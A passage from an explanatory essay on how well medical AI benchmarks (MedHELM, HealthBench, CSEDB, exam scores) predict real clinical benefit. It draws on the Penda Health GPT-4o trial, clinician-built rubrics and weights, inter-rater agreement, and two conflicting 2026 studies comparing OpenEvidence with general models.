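Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern. A yellow signal comes with a comment that the clinician can choose to open. With a red signal, the comment opens automatically and the clinician must read it before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. A clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her detect signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist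 later confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who reviewed notes from these visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about 5.5 and 7.2 fewer per 100 visits. These clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the tool could flag them. The share of their visits with a red signal at the tool's first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

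These effects are large, but the physicians judged only the notes. A tool that reminds clinicians to record more will make their notes look better even when the care is the same, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Several authors worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. When Penda's staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

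A randomised trial then measured the tool's effect on patients, enrolling 9,691 people at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither shows that the tool helped patients recover nor rules out a worthwhile benefit. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions and notes.

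The low failure rate explains part of this. If 98 out of 100 patients avoid treatment failure without the tool, even a perfect assistant can prevent only two failures in the first fortnight. The benefit of a better decision may also come later, as with the infant whose heart defect might otherwise have gone unnoticed for months.

Much of the tool's success seems to come from its design, which a medical exam doesn't test. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. When the software raised too many red warnings, clinicians started to ignore them.

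Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Slower reasoning models are better at difficult health questions, but Penda found that clinicians needed advice while they could still act on it. GPT-4o scored 67% on the NEJM questions in the stress tests, and GPT-5 scored 81%. A hospital that ranked models only by accuracy would have rejected the kind of model that reduced errors in Nairobi.

### Does a higher-ranked model bring more benefit?

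Penda's studies show that a model can be useful in a good tool. But every clinician who had the tool used the same model, so the studies can't show whether one with a higher benchmark score would have been more useful.

Some evidence does suggest that models with higher exam scores also give answers that clinicians rate more highly. A 2026 comparison in Nature Medicine tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). The general models did better on 500 MedQA questions. Clinicians also rated the general models' answers to real queries higher, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

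However, the study found only that one group of products beat another on both measures, and two unrelated measures would agree on which group was better half the time. The clinical tools are also built to look up references, so an exam may not show them at their best. Clinicians' ratings of an answer also don't directly measure benefit to patients. Kim and Yoon's comparison of MedQA with clinical tasks covers many more models, but it relied mostly on multiple-choice results.

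To test the rankings properly, researchers would put several models into the same tool, assign clinicians to them at random and compare the results with the models' benchmark scores. None of the trials described here did this. One reason is the number of patients it would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

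7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients with one model and 1.6% with another, that comes to about 17,000 patients per model. (The true number would be higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.) The developers would probably have replaced both models before the trial ended.

Errors are much more common than treatment failures, so a trial that measures errors can be smaller. If clinicians make diagnostic errors in 29% of visits with one model and 26% with another, about 3,500 visits per model would be enough to detect the difference. The hospital could answer its own question with an even smaller trial. If its doctors would accept 70% of model A's letters and 81% of model B's, as in the invented example from the first section, about 240 letters per model would probably reveal the difference. This trial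 would take a busy ward a few weeks, and it would test the right task in the right format with the people who will use the model.

The doctors' approval is still only an indirect measure of good care, and it can mislead. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and others of health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The model led them to reconsider their decisions, and they viewed the notes written with its help more favourably, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The hospital should therefore also take a sample of the letters its doctors accepted and check every medicine and dose against the patient's record.

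## What do clinicians add when they help build a benchmark?

In the letter trial, the hospital's doctors would only accept or reject what the models had written. Sayed and Schuldt want experts involved much earlier, when somebody decides what a benchmark should test. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's usefulness depends on which tasks come up, how often, and how much harm its mistakes do.
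2. People who do the work know these things.
3. People who choose tasks without this knowledge make mistakes that lean the same way, so adding more benchmarks doesn't cancel them out.
4. Practitioners should therefore take part in the choice.

### How often, and how bad

The first step is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a task makes up a share f of the work, a model gets it wrong a share e of the time, and each mistake does an amount of harm c. The model's total harm is then

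f₁e₁c₁ + f₂e₂c₂ + …

A leaderboard gives each task a weight. It is guaranteed to rank models by the harm they do only if each weight is proportional to f × c, where f is how often the task comes up and c is how bad a mistake on it is.

In an invented example, model A gives a wrong dose in 0.5% of its letters and leaves out the follow-up appointment in 4%. Model B's figures are 1.5% and 1%. If both mistakes count equally, B is better, with 2.5 mistakes per hundred letters against A's 4.5. If a wrong dose counts ten times as much as a missing appointment, A is better, with a weighted total of 9 against B's 16. The models tie when a wrong dose counts three times as much. A programmer can count the mistakes, but a doctor who has treated patients after such mistakes is better placed to judge whether a wrong dose is more or less than three times as harmful.

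### Could records and usage logs supply the same knowledge?

A hospital's archive is a better source than its doctors for how often things happen. It shows how many discharge summaries each ward writes and how many medicines those summaries list, whereas a doctor's estimate may depend too much on memorable patients.

Usage logs, which store the requests people send to a model, are less reliable. Arena's requests, for example, come largely from programmers and hobbyists. If a hospital's current tool writes poor letters, staff will stop asking for them, and letters will be missing from the log even if staff still need them.

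Neither source describes a good letter in much detail. Benchmark builders often use what a doctor wrote at the time as the reference answer, but that doctor may have been in a hurry. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that some reference summaries of X-ray and scan reports contained facts from elsewhere in the patient's record, which the models were not given. They used a language model to find such cases, so checking records doesn't always take a doctor. The cases did not affect the ranking.

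The harm from mistakes is harder to measure with data. Incident reports help, but they include only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. Clinicians' knowledge therefore seems most valuable for judging what is acceptable and what is dangerous, and least valuable for counting how often things happen.

### Do outsiders choose badly, and do insiders choose well?

Medical leaderboards rely on exams and systematically neglect letters, billing and follow-up. This doesn't prove that the people who built them lacked medical knowledge, since most computer scientists have been patients and know that hospitals send letters. If the builders chose exams for convenience, a doctor's advice will change little unless the doctor's hospital also provides data.

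Professional examiners wrote MedQA's questions, so a benchmark can be entirely the work of experts and still test the wrong thing.

Specialists can also share a blind spot. Dehghani and colleagues describe GLUE, a suite of eight tasks that specialists in language processing built and presented as a test of general language understanding. Others in the field adopted it, and most papers on new language models reported results on it. Yet seven of the eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which favours models designed to read them together.

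Sayed and Schuldt cite a paper by Dehghani and colleagues for their claim about experts. But in its main text, Dehghani and colleagues never argue that domain experts should choose the tasks, and they mention expertise only as one reason human raters disagree. They recommend shared guidelines for building benchmarks, statistical tests, and benchmarks that change over time.

### Five points where a doctor can help

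Suppose the hospital wants to build a test of discharge summaries. A doctor from its wards could contribute by:

- naming the tasks, for instance by pointing out that a patient who moves to a nursing home needs a different letter from one who goes home
- writing the items, perhaps by picking a record in which two entries give different doses
- writing the rubric, which might require a reason for every medicine that the hospital stopped
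- setting the weights, so that a wrong dose costs more points than a clumsy sentence
- judging the models' letters

Builders can involve doctors at some of these points and not others. The medical benchmarks MedHELM, HealthBench and CSEDB involved them in quite different ways.

### How doctors changed MedHELM's task list

The MedHELM team, mostly at Stanford University, started with tasks from the JAMA review of 519 studies, a review Bedi had also led. One clinician helped them arrange these into 98 tasks in five categories and 21 subcategories. They then sent a half-hour survey to 29 doctors from 14 specialties.

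In the first part, the doctors assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and their answers matched the researchers' 96.7% of the time. This agreement mainly shows that the labels are clear, since somebody who has never worked in a hospital could guess that billing belongs under administration. Bedi, Cui and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the list reflects how professionals think about their work.

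The second part was more informative. The doctors rated the list's completeness at 4.21 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant that it covered all routine medical tasks, and they made 107 comments. The researchers then expanded the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. The original list was drawn from published research and one clinician had already worked on it, but it was missing almost a fifth of the final tasks. It took about 15 hours of doctors' time to find them.

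This is the best evidence here that practitioners know things benchmark builders don't, but some of the 23 additional tasks may be old ones that the researchers split in two. The study also had no comparison group of engineers or hospital managers, who might have noticed some of the same gaps.

The panel was also narrow. An earlier version of the paper, by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), shows that 26 of the 29 members worked at Stanford. All were physicians, although MedHELM's own description assigns administrative tasks to administrators, office staff and billing specialists. Physicians may know less about work such as billing than the staff who do it.

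### From a list of tasks to 37 benchmarks

MedHELM has 37 benchmarks for its 121 tasks, so most of the tasks have no benchmark of their own. Nineteen of the benchmarks already existed, five use medical data that nobody had yet turned into a test for language models, and 13 are new.

Twelve of the new benchmarks use patient records. Fourteen of the 37 are private and use data from Stanford's health system or from partners abroad, including counselling sessions in India and care plans from Nigeria. Clinicians may have contributed more by providing access to such data than by giving advice, because a computer scientist who knew about these tasks still couldn't have obtained the records.

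Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, and the benchmark sometimes fits the subcategory poorly. The subcategory "Scheduling resources and staff" includes staff rotas, equipment and stock. Its only benchmark tests whether a model can tell from a patient's notes that the patient is eligible for hospice care. A model's score on that test is almost no evidence of whether it can plan a rota.

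Two benchmarks are close to the hospital's own work. In DischargeMe, a model receives discharge notes and a radiology report, and writes either instructions for the patient or a short account of the hospital stay. In MIMIC-BHC, it condenses discharge notes into a similar account. Both use real records, but a doctor has already gathered most of the facts into one document.

Different models came first on the two benchmarks. On DischargeMe, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini both scored 0.82 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.71. On MIMIC-BHC, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 0.77, against 0.73 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.71 for o3-mini. The team's calculations suggest that the tests can reliably detect gaps this large. So even a suite with suitable tasks may not show which model the hospital should buy.

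### Results by category

Bedi, Cui and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Software marked the answers to questions that had an answer key. For most free-text answers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. These three judges were also among the nine models being ranked.

| Category | Benchmarks | Range of scores | Highest score |
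|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 | o3-mini |
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 | DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 | o3-mini |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The researchers conclude that models are best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration. They suggest that administrative work may involve data that models didn't see in training. The marking could also explain part of the difference. Language models marked all the notes generously, with average marks for clarity between 4.7 and 5. All five administrative benchmarks have an answer key, and on four of them an answer is either right or wrong. The hospital can compare models within a row of the table,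 but it shouldn't conclude from differences between rows that a model is better at writing letters than at billing.

MedHELM's ranking gives every benchmark the same weight, so clinical decision support, with 12 benchmarks, counts for 32% of the ranking, and administration, with five, counts for 14%. The survey did not ask the doctors how much each category should count. Seven of the 12 decision-support benchmarks belong to one subcategory, clinical knowledge, and four of those seven consist of exam-style questions.

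### Two exams and a tie for first place

The 2025 version of the paper had 35 benchmarks, and DeepSeek R1 came first with a win rate of 66%, ahead of o3-mini with 64%. In the version Nature Medicine published in January 2026, with 37 benchmarks, the two models tied at 66%.

The lists in the two papers show that the additions were MedQA and MedMCQA, both made up of exam questions. Among the nine models, o3-mini had the highest score on each, with 0.92 and 0.77. With eight rivals, its 35 benchmarks had given it 280 comparisons, and the two new ones added 16 wins out of 16. Its new win rate should therefore be

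(0.64 × 280 + 16) / 296 ≈ 0.66,

which matches the published figure. The score ranges for the four categories without new benchmarks are the same in both versions, so other changes probably played little part.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues built MedHELM because they thought that exam scores "inadequately reflect" clinical practice. Yet adding two more exams moved o3-mini from second place to a tie for first. o3-mini was already ahead on average score in the 2025 version, by 0.77 to 0.75, so the winner also depended on how the team combined the scores.

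DeepSeek R1's results show how much the rest of the suite matters. Averaged over the four sets of exam-style questions, its score is 0.745, level with Llama 3.3 and behind five other models. A leaderboard with only those four sets would have put it in the lower half, yet it tied for first on clinical notes and on the suite as a whole. (It may have lost some exam points for format, because the software accepts only the letter of the right answer.)

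### How far did Gemini 2.0 Flash fall?

Bedi, Cui and colleagues compared the models' rankings on MedHELM with those on Arena and HELM to show that general leaderboards can mislead hospitals. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on Arena but in the 44th on MedHELM. The researchers call shifts of more than 20 points "clinically significant", though they didn't link such shifts to any effect on patients.

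The drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model's percentile can fall this far when it is compared with stronger models. The 86th percentile was 31st place among 224 models, many of them weak, while the 44th was sixth place among nine well-known ones.

Comparing the same models on both lists is fairer. The paper gives Arena positions for six of the nine models, and among those six, Gemini 2.0 Flash was fourth on Arena and last on MedHELM. Among the five of those that HELM ranked, it was second on HELM and last on MedHELM. The model did worse on medical work than its general rankings suggested, but only by two or three places.

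Doctors can't take much credit for revealing this either. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already fifth of the six models on the four sets of exam-style questions, which need no survey of clinicians. Its fall shows that medical and general rankings differ, which engineers could have discovered by themselves.

### HealthBench: doctors write the rubrics

For HealthBench, OpenAI used physicians at a different stage, to write the rubrics for scoring a model's replies to 5,000 health conversations. MedHELM's judges use the same broad criteria for nearly all free-text answers, with instructions adapted to each benchmark. Rubrics for individual questions can be more precise. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain could require advice to call an ambulance. Bedi, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that MedHELM might benefit from such rubrics.

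They also criticise HealthBench's rubrics for rewarding exhaustive, cautious answers. They give no figures, but a rubric that lists ten useful facts worth one point each could have this effect. A page-long reply that mentions all ten would get full marks, while a three-sentence reply with the four most important facts would get 4 out of 10. The rubric could prevent this only by deducting points for padding or by giving the important facts many more points.

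Whether such caution is a fault depends on the reader. A worried person at home with nobody to ask may need the complete answer, while a doctor on a ward wants the four facts and can ask for more. Even good physicians could write a rubric with the person at home in mind and produce a test that misleads a hospital buying a model for its doctors. MedHELM is open to a similar criticism because its judges score completeness but not brevity specifically.

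The MedHELM team also objects to HealthBench's choice of task. HealthBench tests a single reply with no follow-up questions, and it leaves out structured work such as writing notes, reviewing orders and summarising research. Better rubrics can't fix these gaps, which follow from the decision to test health conversations.

### CSEDB: doctors set the weights

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most use of doctors' knowledge of how much harm mistakes can cause. Its benchmark, CSEDB, has 2,069 free-text questions, mainly in Chinese, from 26 hospital departments. It scores answers on 30 criteria, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness.

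Seven senior clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate alone and then rate again wherever the panel disagrees too much. After three rounds they had agreed on all 30. Ignoring a severe allergy and missing a lethal drug interaction have a weight of 5, while correctly interpreting a test report has a weight of 1. If s is a model's score on a question, from 0 to 1, its total is

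(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

This is close to the harm formula, but the weights reflect only how bad a mistake is, not how often the situation arises. The scale also lets a fatal mistake count at most five times as much as a minor one, even if a panel thinks it is a hundred times worse. Some of the weights are puzzling, such as the 1 given to "critical clinical data errors", which is the level for harm that doctors can reverse.

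Another 32 specialists revised the questions and wrote the marking standards. Of the 26 departments, 22 had only one specialist, so the questions on children's medicine, for example, depend on one paediatrician's idea of good care.

The six models averaged 57.2% overall, 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk situations than in ordinary ones. A hospital would want to know about this drop, which could be measured only because doctors had first decided which situations were high-risk.

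MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker, came first, 15.3% ahead of the next model. Medlinker is also the first affiliation listed on the paper. Wang, Tang and colleagues had three other language models judge the answers and got almost the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge. When professional translators put 210 questions into English, MedGPT still led by about 10%.

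But neither check deals with the choice of criteria. A company that trains its model to avoid certain dangers may honestly believe that those are the ones worth testing. On HealthBench's Consensus questions, whose criteria Medlinker did not set, MedGPT led DeepSeek-R1 by about one point (0.902 to 0.893). This shows that a model's lead can vary a great deal between two benchmarks that doctors helped to build. It doesn't prove that CSEDB favours MedGPT, because HealthBench scores that high leave little room for a larger gap.

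| Decision | MedHELM | CSEDB |
|---|---|---|
| Naming tasks | Researchers and one clinician; 29 doctors reviewed the list | Seven senior clinicians with data and AI specialists |
| Writing items | Mostly existing tests and patient records | 32 specialists revised invented cases |
| Writing rubrics | The same broad criteria for most free text | Specialists, for each question |
| Setting weights | Equal for every benchmark | Seven senior clinicians |
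| Judging answers | Three language models; 20 clinicians rated a sample | One language model; cancer specialists rated a sample |

CSEDB involved doctors at more points than MedHELM did, but its cases are invented, while many of MedHELM's come from real records. Real records with crude weights might be more useful to the hospital than invented cases with careful weights.

### The missing comparison

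None of these studies compares tasks that experts chose with tasks that engineers chose. MedHELM differs from general leaderboards in its subject, data and scoring as well as its use of doctors, so nobody can tell which of these differences changed the ranking.

A hospital group could test directly what clinicians add by asking a team of doctors and a team of engineers to each build a benchmark for discharge summaries, with the same budget and access to records. Without equal access, the doctors' benchmark might be better just because they had better data. A third team could build one entirely from counts in the records and usage logs. Each team would then rank the same dozen or so models.

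The models would then write letters for real patients. Doctors outside the teams would check the letters for wrong doses, missing appointments and other mistakes, without knowing which model wrote which letter. The best benchmark would be the one whose ranking best matched their results. If the engineers did as well as the doctors, hospitals could let engineers choose the tasks and save the doctors' time for marking.

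## How far can expert judgement be trusted?

In that experiment, doctors' marks would determine which benchmark was best. This works only if the marks depend more on the letter than on which doctor read it. Researchers check this by having several doctors mark the same answers and comparing the scores.

### Measuring agreement

A common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much scores differ between letters with how much doctors disagree about the same letter. For two doctors, one version is

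ICC = (M_letters − M_error) / M_letters.

M_letters grows as the letters' average scores spread out. M_error grows as the doctors disagree more, not counting disagreement that comes from one doctor being stricter throughout. An ICC of 1 means the doctors see the same differences between the letters, and an ICC near 0 means their scores have almost nothing in common.

Suppose one doctor gives four letters 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and another gives the same letters 3, 2, 5 and 4. M_letters is 2.67 and M_error is 0.67, so the ICC is 0.75.

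This version measures how reliable the average of the two doctors' scores is. The ordinary correlation r between the two doctors' scores is lower, 0.60 in this example. If both doctors' scores are equally spread out, ICC = 2r / (1 + r).

### MedHELM's check on 56 answers

MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to mark most free-text answers. To test the jury, Bedi and colleagues asked 20 clinicians to rate 56 answers (31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions) for accuracy, completeness and clarity. At least two clinicians rated each answer. The table gives the ICCs from the preprint, with 95% intervals in brackets.

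| Comparison | All 56 answers | Notes | Replies to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |
| LLM jury with clinicians | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) with clinicians | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) with clinicians | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |

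An ICC of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.27 between two clinicians' scores, so one clinician's score is a poor predictor of another's.

The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, argues that the jury can save clinicians' scarce time because it agreed with them more closely than they agreed with each other. The test is too small to show closer agreement, since the interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury could be much worse than another clinician or considerably better. The test is also too small to show that the jury is better than BERTScore, a much simpler program that compares an answer with a reference text.

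The comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared it with the average of the clinicians, but compared the clinicians with each other one to one. An average contains less random error, which makes it easier to agree with. If any two clinicians correlate at r, one clinician should correlate with the average of two others at

r / √((1 + r)/2).

With r = 0.27, this gives about 0.34, or an ICC of about 0.5. Compared on equal terms, another clinician would probably have roughly matched the jury or done slightly better.

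The notes matter most to the hospital because they are closest to discharge summaries. On these notes, the jury reached only 0.31, with an interval that includes zero. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference note, did better, but with 31 notes that may be due to chance.

The researchers also rescaled every rater's scores to remove differences in strictness. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the hospital has to decide which letters are good enough to send. If a jury scored every letter two points higher than the doctors did, its ICC after rescaling would be perfect, but it would pass letters the doctors would reject.

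The researchers also checked the scores by swapping the jury's members. The seven possible juries gave similar scores, with average correlations above 0.85. The language models therefore agree with one another, but they could also do so by making the same mistakes.

The 56 answers show some relationship between the jury's marks and clinicians' marks, which justifies a larger test but not replacing the clinicians.

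### Over 400 doctors in Beijing

A study led by Beijing Friendship Hospital used a much larger group of more than 400 doctors. They scored answers from five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1) on real cases from seven departments, including cardiology and ophthalmology, without knowing which model had written each answer. According to Beijing Daily's *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026), senior doctors rated the models differently from younger ones, and ratings also differed between regions. An AI grader ranked a different model first than the doctors did.

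The newspaper doesn't give the size of these differences. They would affect the ranking if younger doctors preferred a different model, but not if they were simply more generous to every model.

Li Jian, a radiologist on the research team, thinks the AI grader disagreed because it accepts only a standard answer, while real cases often allow several. For chest pain, a cardiologist first looks for coronary disease, a lung specialist considers a clot in the lungs, and an emergency doctor immediately does an ECG. Each is right by the standards of their own specialty. This explanation is plausible, though the AI grader may also have given higher scores to a certain style of answer.

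If Li is right, some disagreement between doctors is useful information, and a single average hides it. The hospital should consider this when it chooses its judges, because the family doctors who read discharge summaries may want something different from what ward doctors think they want.

### General models beat OpenEvidence

Two studies from 2026 compared OpenEvidence, an AI search engine for doctors, with general models. In both, doctors judged answers to real questions without knowing which system had written them, but the studies reached opposite conclusions.

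The first is the Nature Medicine comparison mentioned earlier, by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. Its 2025 preprint, by Vishwanath and colleagues, used only MedQA and HealthBench. The published version, from June 2026, includes newer general models and a third test, which uses 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's own version of GPT while at work. Twelve clinicians scored the answers, three to each answer, from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores come from *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article on the German news site heise.

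| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 questions | Clinicians' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The clinicians barely agreed on single answers, according to the *Peer Review File*, in which Nature Medicine published the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Yet all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

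The two findings are compatible because each clinician gave about 150 ratings, or 25 per system, and random disagreements about single answers largely cancel out in an average. Doctors can therefore rank systems fairly consistently even when they can't agree on whether a particular answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its total is the plain mean of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Had it also scored 3.37 on clarity, it would have been 0.15 behind Claude instead of 0.28. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or invented content.

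### What the reviewers objected to

The original study had no clinicians as judges. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, its grader and the top-scoring model. The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and added the test with clinicians' own questions. The reviewer considered the panel an improvement, but noted that the judging models were still among the models being tested. The researchers agreed to the reviewer's request to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

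The same reviewer worried that the general models had seen the public test questions in training. This is unlikely for the clinicians' questions, because NYU Langone had never published them.

Another objection was harder to answer. The researchers queried the general models through a software interface (API) but typed the questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden settings might shorten or change the answers. They replied that the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the researchers declined because format is part of what a doctor gets from each product. That makes sense for a hospital buying a finished product, but it means the ratings measure more than medical knowledge.

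### OpenEvidence beats general models

The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a preprint later in June. It used Real-POCQi, a collection of 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week. For each question, a doctor from the relevant specialty saw answers from two of four systems and said which was better on five criteria, or that they were about equal.

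The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

Many comparisons were close. When doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15% of the time, and rated them equal the other 40% of the time. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy falls to 9.6 points.

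These doctors didn't agree closely either. Two doctors who saw the same pair of answers gave ratings within one step of each other about 75% of the time, but on a five-step scale, random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 for ease of checking.

| | NYU study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | 100 from users of a hospital's version of GPT | 620 from users of OpenEvidence |
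| Judges | 12 US clinicians | 149 US doctors in 36 states |
| Matched to specialty | No known matching | Yes |
| Method | Score each answer alone | Compare two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | Direct connection, June 2026 |
| Money | Public and foundation grants, according to the preprint | OpenEvidence paid the judges |
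| Published material | Scoring guide and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

### Why did the winners differ?

Newer general models can't explain the reversal, since they would have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, and finished ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June.

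The choice of questions probably affected the results. Each study took its real questions from the users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool won. Doctors don't choose their tools at random. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical research centre, tells Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that he looks up simple things such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, questions from OpenEvidence's users will include too many that suit it, and questions from GPT's users will include too few. That would be benchmark selection bias, even though every question is real and comes from a doctor.

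But it can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still came first, with a smaller lead of 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence was far behind on HealthBench. The two teams used different samples of HealthBench questions, and they also marked the answers differently. At NYU, language models applied HealthBench's rubrics, while Feng and colleagues asked doctors which of two answers was better.

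Presentation may also have contributed. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same format, which would have helped OpenEvidence if its layout contributed to its poor clarity score at NYU.

One could find out more by swapping parts of the studies. NYU's clinicians could use the NYU scoring guide to rate the answers that Feng and colleagues published. If the clinicians preferred the general models again, the questions would no longer be a likely explanation. Outsiders can't run the reverse experiment until NYU releases all its questions.

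Neither study would settle the hospital's choice. Feng and colleagues excluded requests for documentation and summaries, so their real questions include no requests for discharge letters.

### Length, citations and familiarity

Real-POCQi also shows how much doctors' ratings depend on things other than the facts in an answer. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy under different conditions. (The rows for length and membership combine doctors who saw citations with doctors who didn't.)

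| Condition | Lead on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctor sees only the text | 24.7 |
| Doctor sees the text and citations | 35.7 |
| OpenEvidence's answer is the longer one | 35.9 |
| OpenEvidence's answer is the shorter one | 17.2 |
| Doctor has an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 |
| Doctor has no account | 22.6 |

The researchers randomly chose which doctors saw citations, so the first two rows are a fair comparison. The answers were worded the same in both groups, yet OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points larger when its sources were visible. The citations may have helped doctors recognise a correct answer, or may have made an ordinary answer look more trustworthy.

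The doctors who saw no citations also had to rate the quality of the sources, and they gave OpenEvidence its largest lead on that criterion, 38.8 points. Some answers name guidelines in the text, so the doctors had some basis for their ratings, but a good overall impression of the answers probably also influenced them.

All four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5, which gave the shorter answer 83% of the time, had a win difference of −23.2 in those cases and 2.1 in the rest. A longer answer can be better because it includes an important exception, but length alone doesn't make it more accurate. OpenEvidence led even when its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain why it won.

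Half of the doctors submitted their ratings of a pair of answers within 127 seconds. A specialist can spot a familiar mistake in that time, but could hardly look up many of the facts in two detailed answers. The accuracy ratings therefore partly measure how accurate the answers seemed.

In the NYU study, style may have helped the general models instead. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Spichak that its overall ratings would favour these models because they are more fluent and conversational. Doctors' overall ratings of a letter are therefore a poor way for a hospital to find out whether the doses in it are right.

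### Language models as substitute judges

Marking one model's free-text answers with MedHELM's jury of language models costs less than $1,000, by Bedi and colleagues' upper estimate. This low cost is useful only if the jury marks answers as doctors would.

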